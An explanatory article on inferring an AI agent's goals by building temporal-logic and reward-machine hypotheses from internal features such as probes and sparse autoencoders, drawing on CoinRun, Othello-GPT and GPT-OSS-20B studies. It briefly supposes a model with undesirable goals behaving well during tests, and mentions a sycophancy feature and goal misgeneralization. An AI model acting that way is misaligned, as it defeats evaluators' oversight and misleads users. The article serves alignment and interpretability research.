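# Using a model's own internal features to state hypotheses about its goals

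## Goal hypotheses, the statements they are built from, and internal features

A goal hypothesis is a precise guess about what a trained system is trying to achieve. It is a formula or small program that specifies the outcomes, or the whole histories of events, that the system tries to bring about. Knowing what developers rewarded in training is not enough to identify the goal, because a system that earns high reward may have learned to pursue something that was only correlated with what they rewarded.

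Researchers build goal hypotheses from simple true-or-false statements such as "the agent is at the coin". A goal grammar is the set of rules for combining these statements, and an atomic predicate is a statement that the grammar does not break down further. In most work, a person writes the atomic predicates by observing the environment from outside. Alternatively, researchers can take them from the system's own internals, the numbers that a neural network computes between input and action. The grammars come from formal logic and reinforcement learning, and the methods for interpreting the numbers come from interpretability research, which studies what trained networks compute internally. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have applied the whole procedure to a large model, so most of the evidence for it concerns individual parts.

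### A coin at the right-hand wall

Suppose an agent learns to move through mazes by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to raise a numerical reward. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it touches a coin. In every training maze the coin is at the right-hand wall, and we assume for simplicity that the agent can touch that wall only from the coin's square. After training, the agent goes there quickly and reliably. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand wall" explain everything it has done equally well, and more recordings from the same kind of maze would not distinguish between them.

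The example simplifies an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which used CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game. In their training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication. *CoinRun* (2023) states the tie formally. Let R be the reward for getting the coin and R′ the reward for first getting to the right of the level. On the training levels R = R′, so the same behaviour is best for both. Only a level where the two goals favour different behaviour can separate them, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these "distinguishing levels".

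A little variation in the coin's position during training can change what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for it much more often. In the replication, spreading coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

In the original experiment, "reach the wall" also turned out to be wrong. The researchers made the end wall permeable, and in all 114 cases in which the agent reached it, the agent passed through and kept going right. Its goal looked like "move right". However, the critic, the part of the training set-up that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, which did not match the goal suggested by the agent's behaviour. An investigator who had written down only the predicates "at the coin" and "at the wall" could have tested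 the agent on a level that distinguishes them, rejected the coin, settled on the wall and never noticed the mistake.

### Combining statements over time

Three example predicates for the maze are *coin* (the agent is touching the coin), *wall* (it is touching the right-hand wall) and *lava* (it is standing on lava). The connectives "and", "or" and "not" combine predicates evaluated at the same moment. For example, "coin and not wall" is true when the agent is touching the coin but not the right-hand wall, which never happens in training.

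Goals usually concern a stretch of time, and linear temporal logic adds operators for this. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, give the standard grammar, where p stands for any atomic predicate and φ and ψ for any formulas already built:

φ ::= p | not φ | φ or ψ | next φ | φ until ψ

The other operators are shorthand. "φ and ψ" means "not (not φ or not ψ)", "eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means "not eventually not φ".

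These formulas are true or false of a trace, a list a₀, a₁, …, aₙ in which each entry is the set of predicates that hold at that moment. The predicate p holds at moment i if p belongs to aᵢ. "Next φ" holds at i if there is a following moment and φ holds there. "φ until ψ" holds at i if ψ holds at some moment j, no earlier than i, and φ holds at every moment from i up to but not including j. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at moment 0. Four short traces show the differences:

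| Trace | eventually coin | eventually wall | (not lava) until coin | always not lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run: { }, { }, {coin, wall} | true | true | true | true |
| Careless training run: { }, {lava}, {coin, wall} | true | true | false | false |
| New maze, agent passes the coin by: { }, { }, {wall} | false | true | false | true |
| New maze, agent stops at the coin: { }, {coin} | true | false | true | true |

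The first two columns match on both training runs and differ on both runs in new mazes, which illustrates the coin-and-wall problem.

### Goals with stages

Some goals come in stages, and a small machine with memory is often easier to read than a formula for such goals. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a simple reward machine over a set P of predicates as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of states, u₀ is the starting state, and F is a set of terminal states, which end the task. The function δᵤ : U × 2^P → U ∪ F gives the next state, and δᵣ : U × 2^P → ℝ gives the reward, where 2^P is the set of all subsets of P. At each step, the machine takes one entry of a trace as input, moves to its next state, and outputs a reward.

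In the running example, an agent in an office must fetch coffee and bring it to a certain room without stepping on the decorations. The machine needs two nonterminal states, u₀ and u₁. In u₀, the agent has no coffee, and the machine moves to u₁ when *coffee* becomes true. In u₁, the machine moves to a terminal state and gives a reward of 1 when *office* becomes true. In either state, stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward.

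*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes a run on the same office map. The agent starts at square (4,6), steps left onto the coffee machine at (3,6), steps back, and goes down twice to the office at (4,4). Its trace is { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}. The reward machine stays in u₀ for the first entry, moves to u₁ on the second, stays there for the next two, and gives a reward of 1 on the last. An agent that walked straight down to (4,4) would end in the same square but get no reward. A reward that depends only on the agent's position can't express this difference, so the reward machine has to record whether the agent has visited the coffee machine.

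A reward machine needs only one non-terminal state for "reach the coin", which has no stages, but two for "reach the coin, then come back to the start". Reward machines can track any condition that requires only finite memory, but they cannot express a reward that depends on an unbounded count, such as how many times the agent has visited a square.

The coin-and-wall tie also appears in this setting. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) note in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that different reward machines can encode the same reward function, because they need to agree only on the label sequences that the environment permits. In the training mazes, *coin* and *wall* always become true together, so training cannot distinguish a machine that rewards *coin* from one that rewards *wall*.

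### A goal as a program

A formula is either true or false, but many goals can be met to different degrees, which a program can represent by returning a score. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, studied goals of this kind in people. They put participants in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked each to invent a single-player game with a scoring rule. They then translated the resulting 98 games by hand into a small programming language. Every program has a "preferences" section, which describes what should happen, and a scoring section, which turns satisfied preferences into points. Set-up instructions and ending conditions are optional.

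The preferences consist of predicates, such as whether the agent holds an object or whether one object is in or on another, and temporal terms such as "once" and "then", which serve the same purpose as the operators above. The language suited what participants invented. They reused a few structures heavily, with the five most common making up 47.5% of all occurrences, but they also came up with unique ones, as half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once.

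A later version of the language, for a game in which players launch a ball, is simpler to read. One participant in Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, wanted the ball to land in a grey basket, for 10 points, and gave 2 points for breaking a box on the way. The program checks the basket with an "at-end" operator, after everything has come to rest, and the boxes with "once", at any point in flight. In the same style, a goal hypothesis for the maze agent could read:

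```
(preference got_coin     (once (touching agent coin)))
(preference touched_lava (once (on agent lava)))
(scoring (+ (* 10 (count-once got_coin))
            (* -5 (count-once touched_lava))))
```

The training run in the table scores 10, the careless run scores 5, and the run that bypasses the coin scores 0. Replacing *coin* with *wall* in the first line gives the rival hypothesis, under which the run that bypasses the coin scores 10.

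Scoring actual behaviour requires deciding when "touching" and "on" are true, and these decisions affect what the goals mean. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the bedroom study, describes an interpreter that turns each program into a state machine, much like a reward machine, and runs it on a recording of play. The researchers had to implement each predicate for the simulator. They left out a few rare predicates that were too complex, preferring in those cases to miss events that had happened rather than count events that had not.

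### Where the formulas get their meaning

The labelling function, L, is the rule for such decisions. In its simplest form, it maps each state s of the environment to the set of predicates true in that state, L : S → 2^P. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead define it on transitions, L(s, a, s′), where action a leads from s to s′, because some predicates describe events. Either way, L turns a history into a trace of predicate sets. When L is defined on states, the history s₀, s₁, …, sₙ becomes the trace L(s₀), L(s₁), …, L(sₙ).

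The truth of a formula depends on the history only through the labels assigned by L. An atomic predicate p holds at moment i exactly when p belongs to L(sᵢ). Every other rule of the grammar determines the truth of a longer formula only from the truth of shorter ones, at the same moment or at other moments. A reward machine also takes only labels as input, and a goal program accesses the world only through its predicates.

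The same formula therefore expresses different goals under different labelling functions. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Under the hypothesis "eventually at the target", the agent mostly fails at its goal if the labelling function L marks targets by shape, and mostly succeeds if L marks them by colour.

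It also follows that if L gives two histories the same labels, every hypothesis in the grammar treats them alike. If the only labels are *coin*, *wall* and *lava*, no formula can express "keep moving right", however rich the temporal operators. Parac and colleagues state the corresponding requirement for reward machines, that the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the reward. They add that errors in detecting events lead a learning algorithm to the wrong machine. Their method handles noisy detectors by keeping a probability for each event, but a person still has to list the events.

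Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, call the reliance on a predefined labelling function "a critical bottleneck" and try to remove it by inferring L and the machine together from an agent's behaviour. If the agent chooses differently in the same environment state after two different histories, those histories must have left the machine in different states, and L must label them in a way that allows this. The method works on small grid worlds, but it returns one of possibly many pairs of L and machine that would produce the same behaviour, and its labels are bare symbols attached to states of the environment. All the predicates so far, whether a person wrote them or an algorithm found them, are external predicates in that they apply to states of the environment.

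### Predicates on the network's own activations

A neural network computes in layers. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers, and this list is the layer's activation, written h. If the layer has 512 neurons, h is a vector of 512 numbers, one per neuron. An internal predicate is a statement about h rather than about the maze:

p is true at moment t if and only if g(hₜ) > θ

Here g is a function that maps the activation to a single number, and θ is a threshold. Given several such functions g₁, …, gₖ, the internal labelling function maps hₜ to the set of pᵢ for which gᵢ(hₜ) > θᵢ. The grammar does not have to change, because "eventually", "until", reward machines and programs need only a list of label sets.

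*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) uses a closely related construction to verify physical systems. It defines each predicate as true when a continuous state lies in a certain region of space. Similarly, an internal predicate is true when the model's activations lie in a certain region of activation space. When g is linear, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

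Using an internal feature changes what the hypothesis is about. If *coin* is internal, "eventually coin" is true when the network comes to represent the coin as reached, whether or not it has been. This can be useful for studying goals, because an agent that misrepresents the coin's location and walks confidently to the wrong spot fails by the external predicate even though it was clearly pursuing the coin.

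The simplest choice of g is a single neuron's value. But neurons often make poor predicates because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Two other choices have become standard.

A **linear probe** is a linear classifier that an investigator trains to read a chosen property from activations. She records h at many moments and labels each y = 1 if the property holds and y = 0 if not. She then fits a weight vector w, called the probe direction, and a number b so that σ(w·h + b) is as close as possible to y, where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The resulting function is g(h) = w·h + b, and θ = 0 corresponds to a predicted probability of one half.

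Probes can recover a fair amount of an agent's picture of its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies linear and small non-linear probes to GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, as it navigates grid worlds, and decodes a "cognitive map" of the grid from its activations. It then compares the model's moves with the decoded map to see whether they make sense given what the model appears to believe. This comes close to using internal predicates, though the researchers still chose which properties to look for.

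A **sparse autoencoder** needs no such choice. It is a second, smaller piece of machinery that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The directions, with the strength at which each is active on a given input, are its features, and the whole set is its dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained such autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a 512-neuron layer of a small language model, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. With the symbols slightly simplified, their autoencoder is:

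```
encoder:  f = ReLU(E(h − c) + e)
decoder:  ĥ = D f + c
loss:     average over the data of  ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁
```

The encoder subtracts a fixed vector c from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix E, and adds a second fixed vector e. ReLU then replaces negative numbers with zero, so f is a list of non-negative feature strengths. The decoder multiplies f by a matrix D and adds c back. The columns of D are the feature directions, each of length 1. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second term, λ times the sum of the feature strengths, pushes most of them to zero.

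Take a layer with two neurons and a dictionary of three features. Let c = (0, 0) and e = (−1, −1, −1). The rows of E are (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the columns of D are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). For the activation h = (3, 4):

- E h = (−1, 1, 5), and adding e gives (−2, 0, 4), so f = (0, 0, 4).
- The reconstruction is ĥ = 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2).
- The squared error is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. With λ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the loss is 3.

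The strengths (3, 4, 0) would have reproduced h exactly, but with a penalty of 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. Using one feature with a small error therefore gives a lower total loss than using two features with no error, which makes the code sparse.

If the third feature tends to be strong when the maze agent touches the coin, we can define the predicate *coin* as f₃ > 1. This predicate is true at h = (3, 4). At h = (3, 0), the encoder gives f = (2, 0, 0.8), so the predicate is false even though the third feature is weakly active. With a threshold of 0.5, it would be true.

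Because nobody specifies in advance which features the autoencoder should find, it may find a distinction that no investigator thought of, perhaps something like "there is open space to the right". But someone must then work out what each feature responds to. It is also uncertain whether the features are the network's own units of computation or a convenient description after the fact, and Bricken and colleagues are agnostic on this question.

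With these pieces in place, stating and testing a goal hypothesis in internal terms takes seven steps:

1. Decide whether internal predicates are worth the trouble, or whether external ones will do.
2. Choose candidate features, and the layer and moment at which to read them.
3. Turn each feature into a true-or-false predicate.
4. Repeat the analysis and keep the features that come back.
5. Change the features on purpose and see whether behaviour changes as predicted.
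6. Combine the surviving predicates into goal hypotheses and score these against behaviour.
7. Test the best hypothesis in new situations, and try the whole method on models whose goals are already known.

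## Deciding between outside descriptions and the model's own features

Outside descriptions are easier to use than the model's own features. An investigator who writes "the agent is at the coin" knows what she means and can check it against a recording of the maze. To use an internal feature, she needs access to the network's activations and has to work out what the feature responds to, which she may get wrong. The extra work is only worth it if outside descriptions miss something that matters for identifying goals.

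### How much behaviour reveals about the labels

If an agent's behaviour were enough to recover the predicates that its goal depends on, we would have little reason to look inside the network. Shehab and colleagues tested how much they could infer from behaviour under very favourable conditions. Their algorithm receives a full model of the environment, including the probability that each action leads to each next state. It also receives the agent's history policy, π(a | s, τ), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s after the sequence of states τ. It gets no rewards, labels or reward-machine states, and has to infer the labelling function and the machine's transitions together.

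If the agent acts differently after two histories, the machine must be in different states after them. A solver searches for every combination of labels and transitions that meets this condition. Histories longer than |S| × u² steps provably add no information, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the largest number of states the machine could have. For a grid of 16 squares and at most four machine states, the limit is 256 steps. In the experiments, histories of nine steps were enough.

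In one experiment, a simulated robot patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a 4×4 grid. The algorithm returned 36 solutions, which all had the right rooms and the right order and differed only in the arbitrary names for rooms and machine states. In a warehouse task, the robot moved back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous squares, and the algorithm returned 12 solutions that again differed only in names. The main difficulty was the amount of computation. For the patrol task, the exhaustive method produced 414 million pairs of histories, while a version that searched for pairs on which the remaining candidates differed needed only about 292,000.

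So behaviour can recover labels only up to policy equivalence. Two labelled reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal agents have the same history policy there. In the coin-and-wall mazes, the algorithm would give the shared square a single symbol, and nothing would determine how that symbol applies in a new maze where the coin and the wall are apart.

An internal predicate does not have this gap because it is a rule about activations, so it is either true or false in any maze the investigator can show the network. She can move the coin, run the network, and see whether the feature follows the coin or stays with the wall.

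The investigator could also let the agent play in the new maze and watch where it goes, which is often enough. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the investigator can design the environments and the agent sees everything, acts optimally and generalises perfectly. Language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. But internal predicates can be ambiguous too. If a network has one feature for the coin and another for the wall, the investigator still needs behavioural evidence to tell which one matters to its goal. Since feature dictionaries are large, she may also have more candidates than she would have written herself.

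### Distinctions that people would not choose

A more specific worry about external predicates is that the system may divide up its situation differently from the investigator. The best-studied example is a network that plays Othello, a board game in which two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

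Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves in *Emergent World Representations*. The model saw each game only as a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no information about the board, the colours or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation could not explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers removed all games with one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

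The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% they got wrong on an untrained network. Non-linear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. The network seemed to store the state of the board, but in a complicated form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler explanation by changing the labels. Instead of asking whether a disc was black or white, they asked whether it belonged to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). These were the best accuracies at any layer:

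| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game gives 61.8%.

A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is the current player and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. Suppose the network represents m and t, but not their product. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, am + bt + d. To read the colour, this sum would have to be positive when (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and negative when it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The first two values add to 2d, so d must be positive, but the last two also add to 2d, so d must be negative. Therefore no linear probe can read the colour, although a non-linear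 probe can.

The network's encoding also makes sense given its task. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers (2023)* points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. The colours never appear in the training data.

An investigator who took her predicates from the rulebook would start with "there is a black disc on E4". If she fitted a linear probe for it, she might conclude that the network barely represents the board. "There is a disc of mine on E4" would give her an accurate internal predicate straight away. External predicates can express the same distinction, since "mine" is equivalent to "black and black to move, or white and white to move", but the formulas get longer and she has to think of the distinction first. The example doesn't show what Othello-GPT is trying to achieve, since it learned to predict legal moves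 rather than to win.

People easily understand "mine" and "yours", and Nanda and colleagues remark that in hindsight the choice is perfectly sensible. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, is a harder case. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method for extracting chess concepts from its internals, including some that may go beyond existing human knowledge. They showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. If even players this strong had something to learn, an investigator using ordinary chess vocabulary would probably have no predicate for some of the positions that AlphaZero aims for. But the grandmasters did learn, which suggests that people may be able to recognise a concept from outside once someone has found it inside a network and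 understood it.

A different objection is that a distinction can be readable from a network without being the one the network relies on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by looking at how models adapt to new tasks. For Othello, they gave every board position an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained the model further on a small sample of labelled games, and recorded its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many random labellings and measured two things:

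- **Respecting state:** how often the model makes the same prediction for two move sequences that lead to the same board.
- **Distinguishing state:** how often it makes different predictions for two move sequences that lead to different boards.

A model that generalises in terms of the board should do well on both measures, while one that always predicts 1 would score perfectly on the first and zero on the second. The Othello models were biased towards a coarser distinction, treating boards alike when they allowed the same legal next moves. An ordinary probe would not reveal this, because it cannot show which description the model uses when several are readable from the activations.

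This is compatible with the work of Nanda and colleagues, who changed the network's moves in the predicted way by editing its "mine" and "yours" directions. They tested the task the network was trained for, while Vafa and colleagues tested new ones. A model could use the whole board to work out legal moves and still rely on the list of legal moves when learning another task. Goal hypotheses are supposed to predict behaviour in new situations, so a probe's accuracy in detecting a property is not enough reason to base a hypothesis on that property.

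### Acting on a mistaken picture

Judging a model's goal only by the true state of its environment can make a mistake look like a different goal, as with the maze agent that walks confidently to the wrong spot. The grid-world study of GPT-OSS-20B provides some numbers on how much this matters. The model saw a text map of the whole grid and chose one step at a time towards a goal square. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, with walls of varying density.

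For their main results, the researchers took activations from a middle layer just before the model started to reason. They trained probes to predict what was in a square, such as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, from an activation and the square's coordinates. The non-linear probe was right for about 70% of squares overall. On 11×11 grids it was right for 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps were blurry and often marked several squares near the true goal as the goal. Still, the most likely position for the goal or the agent was on average less than two steps from the true one.

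They then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. All of these mistakes count as evidence against the external hypothesis "the agent is trying to reach the goal". But if the decoded map is right about what the model represents, more than half of them are what we would expect from an agent that is trying to reach the goal and is wrong about where things are.

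However, the true grid predicted the model's moves better than the single best decoded map did. Averaged over the five grid sizes, about 87% of moves were optimal on the true grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map. The difference was clearest on small grids. On 7×7 grids, 86.6% of the moves that were suboptimal on the decoded map were optimal on the true grid, while only 48.3% of those suboptimal on the true grid were optimal on the decoded map. On 15×15 grids, the two figures were nearly equal, at 61.1% and 60.1%. The decoded map became relatively more useful as the task got harder, but it never clearly predicted moves better than the true grid did.

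One likely reason is that some errors in the decoded map come from the probe rather than the model. The researchers suggest another reason, that picking the single most likely position discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But this comparison favors the decoded maps, because a move is more likely to suit at least one candidate when there are more of them. Chance also affects the 57.9% figure. There are only four possible moves, and in open space two are often equally good, so even a randomly wrong map would make some mistakes look sensible.

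A fairer test would use an environment that the agent can only partly see, where its beliefs should differ most from the facts. The researchers tried grids with hidden squares, but GPT-OSS-20B kept backtracking and walking towards known dead ends. This made it hard to tell whether the model lacked ability or goal-directedness, so they went back to fully visible grids. For now, the argument from mistaken beliefs is convincing in principle but has only modest experimental support.

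### Are the internal methods too fragile?

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers are looking for mental states at the wrong level. They consider methods for finding beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models too fragile to answer the questions people care about, such as whether we can trust a model or predict what it will do. They want research to start from behaviour in a wide range of contexts.

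Probes on Othello-GPT give very different results when the pieces are labeled "mine or yours" instead of "black or white", and the same could happen with more complicated concepts. For example, a probe that seems to separate true statements from false ones might really separate what experts widely believe from what they don't, because truth and expert belief rarely differ in the training examples. Similarly, a supposed coin feature might respond to anything small and yellow.

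They also argue that probes are too coarse to distinguish between similar mental states. A builder might plan around a high estimate of costs without believing it, because running out of money would be worse than having some left over. Philosophers call this acceptance. It can guide action as belief does, but it changes with the practical stakes, whereas belief should change only with the evidence. To tell the two apart, we have to vary the stakes and the evidence, which a probe trained on a fixed set of labelled sentences does not do.

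Friedman and Duede take their approach from neuroscience. When weakly electric fish meet, they adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming each other. Scientists first studied this response by applying signals across the whole fish. They realised that prey produce much more localised signals only after observing the fish hunting. When they tried localised signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training, the prompts, the available tools and the amount of earlier conversation.

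In the GPT-OSS-20B study, the researchers added a key to some grids but no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The researchers discovered this from behaviour alone, using only the external predicate "the agent is at the key".

These are good reasons not to read a goal directly off a feature, but weaker reasons against using internal predicates, because the procedure described here still scores its hypotheses against behaviour and tests them in new situations. Friedman and Duede accept that work on internals can produce important results, though they doubt it will provide the largest part of the explanation.

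The Othello example also supports the other side. If we know whose turn it is, "black or white" and "mine or yours" contain the same information, so they imply the same legal moves in every position. We could never tell which of the two the network uses by watching it play legally. The probes did show a difference, and what looked like fragility was a clue about how the network represents the board.

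Behaviour can also mislead, because a model with undesirable goals might behave well during a test to serve those goals. Friedman and Duede recognise this problem but leave open how to design behavioural tests that account for it. Internal evidence could help, but only if the features are reliable in the situations where behaviour is not.

### Comparing systems and describing outcomes

Another advantage of external predicates is that they mean the same thing for every system. "The agent is at the coin" applies to any agent in the maze, whereas a predicate such as f₃ > 1 applies only to one layer of one network, read through one particular autoencoder. If two teams state goal hypotheses about two different models in internal terms, they cannot tell whether the goals are the same until they match the predicates.

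There is some evidence that features can be matched across models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, to predict Othello moves, and found that the models had learned highly similar features of the board. But these models all learned the same game, and its rules largely determine which features are useful. It is risky to assume that models with different training also share features for less well-defined things, such as a user's approval.

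A more basic problem with stating goals in terms of internal features is that people mostly care about what happens in the world. A company that lets a model manage its files wants to know whether the model will delete them, and the state of a "deletion" feature matters only as evidence about that. Similarly, if "eventually coin" is defined by the model's coin feature, a yellow sticker that activates the feature would make the formula true. Taken literally, the formula describes an agent that wants its coin feature to be active, which is usually not what the investigator means.

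*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) discusses a philosophical version of this problem. Many philosophers hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there could be just like someone on Earth and yet have thoughts about that liquid rather than about water. Similarly, two identical networks in different environments might have features that represent different things, so the activations alone would not determine which outcomes a goal hypothesis describes.

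Chalmers suggests including facts about the environment when interpreting a system, or using descriptions that depend less on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". In the maze example, the investigator can include facts about the environment by recording the internal and external versions of *coin* across many mazes and measuring how often they agree. If they agree 95% of the time, she can turn an internal hypothesis into a prediction about the coin with a known error rate. That rate may change in new kinds of maze, so it is worth measuring there too.

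### From a represented content to a goal

Even a reliable feature with a clear meaning does not show what the model wants. Philosophers distinguish between a proposition, such as "the agent is touching the coin", and the attitudes one can take towards it, such as believing, wanting, fearing or supposing it. Chalmers uses "propositional interpretability" for the project of finding out which attitudes a system has towards which propositions, which he contrasts with finding out which concepts are active. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". And if it represents that a war has broken out, it matters greatly whether this is a belief or a goal.

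His ideal is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Current methods are far from producing such a log. An investigator trains a probe on examples where she knows whether the property holds, so at best the probe detects something like a belief. To train a probe for goals in the same way, she would already need to know the system's goals.

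Sparse autoencoders do not need labelled examples, but they seem better at finding concepts than propositions. Chalmers describes a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. One can flatter people without having a concept of flattery, so this feature may indicate a tendency in the model's behaviour rather than something the model represents. Similarly, a feature that is strongly active around coins could mean that a coin is in view, that the agent is heading for one, or that it has just touched one. Only the last matches the predicate *coin* in our example.

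A common view, which Chalmers describes, is that a system wants p roughly when it acts in ways that would bring about p if its beliefs were true. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also look for evidence of desires in how a system acts. They argue that language models represent the world, and that the internal evidence for this is strong by the standards of several philosophical theories. But beliefs and desires also require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that language models have these inconclusive.

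In the goal hypothesis "eventually coin", the feature supplies the content *coin*. To say that the agent wants the coin is to say that it acts to make the formula true, and only its behaviour can support that claim. Internal predicates can also help by showing the beliefs that the common view refers to.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may explain the same agent equally well, even if we take its internal organisation into account. For example, an agent that runs to the wall might want to reach the wall, or it might want the coin and believe that the coin is always there. A probe for the coin's position could help to rule out the second explanation, but such evidence may not always leave just one. When several hypotheses remain, the investigator should report them all.

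### Which predicates to use

External predicates are the better starting point when the investigator is asking about outcomes and can observe the environment and easily vary it. They are also the only option for someone who has no access to the model's activations. In CoinRun, researchers rejected both the coin and the wall as the agent's goal by changing the levels, without examining any neurons.

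Internal predicates become more attractive when the agent is often wrong about its surroundings or cannot see all of them. They are also worth trying when every hypothesis in external terms fails in new situations, which may mean the external vocabulary lacks a distinction the agent relies on. The same applies to systems that outperform human experts, since the experts may not have words for what these systems track.

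For many purposes, it is best to use both. The same entry in a trace can include predicates that describe the environment and predicates that describe the activations. For example, suppose the internal predicate *coin-left* is true when the network represents the coin as being to the agent's left, and the external predicate *moved-left* is true when the agent has just moved left. The formula "always (not coin-left or next moved-left)" then describes an agent that moves left whenever it represents the coin as being there. The formula can hold even when the agent is wrong about where the coin is, and anyone can check whether the agent moved left by watching it.

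Recording both versions of a predicate also helps the investigator interpret individual failures:

| Internal *coin* | External *coin* | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | The agent has reached the coin and represents this correctly |
| true | false | The agent is mistaken, or the feature also responds to something else |
| false | true | The agent has not registered the coin, or the feature misses some cases |
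| false | false | The agent has not reached the coin and does not represent itself as having done so |

For cases in the two middle rows, the investigator has to find out whether the agent or her predicate is wrong. If those rows stay empty in every kind of maze she tries, she can drop the internal predicate and use the external one.

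## Choosing which internal features to use and where to read them

The function g in an internal predicate can come from a single neuron, a probe or a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the investigator's choice determines which distinctions her goal hypotheses can express. She also has to choose where in the network to read the feature, because a network may represent its input at one point and its next action at another.

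### What each kind of feature costs

| Candidate | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | Whose distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Nothing beyond the activations | One number per neuron | Working out what each neuron responds to | The network's |
| Linear probe | Examples with labels for one property | One direction and a threshold | Labelling | The investigator's |
| Non-linear probe | The same, often with more examples | A small network that detects the property | Labelling, and doubt about what the probe adds | The investigator's |
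| SAE feature | A large set of activations without labels | Thousands of directions | Training, then working out what each feature responds to | The network's, filtered by the SAE's training objective |

Neurons take the least extra computation to use because the network already computes them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons as detectors in open-weight language models. They chose neurons based on what made them fire and what they contributed to the output. At spotting harmful text, the neurons mostly beat keyword and similarity searches, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still.

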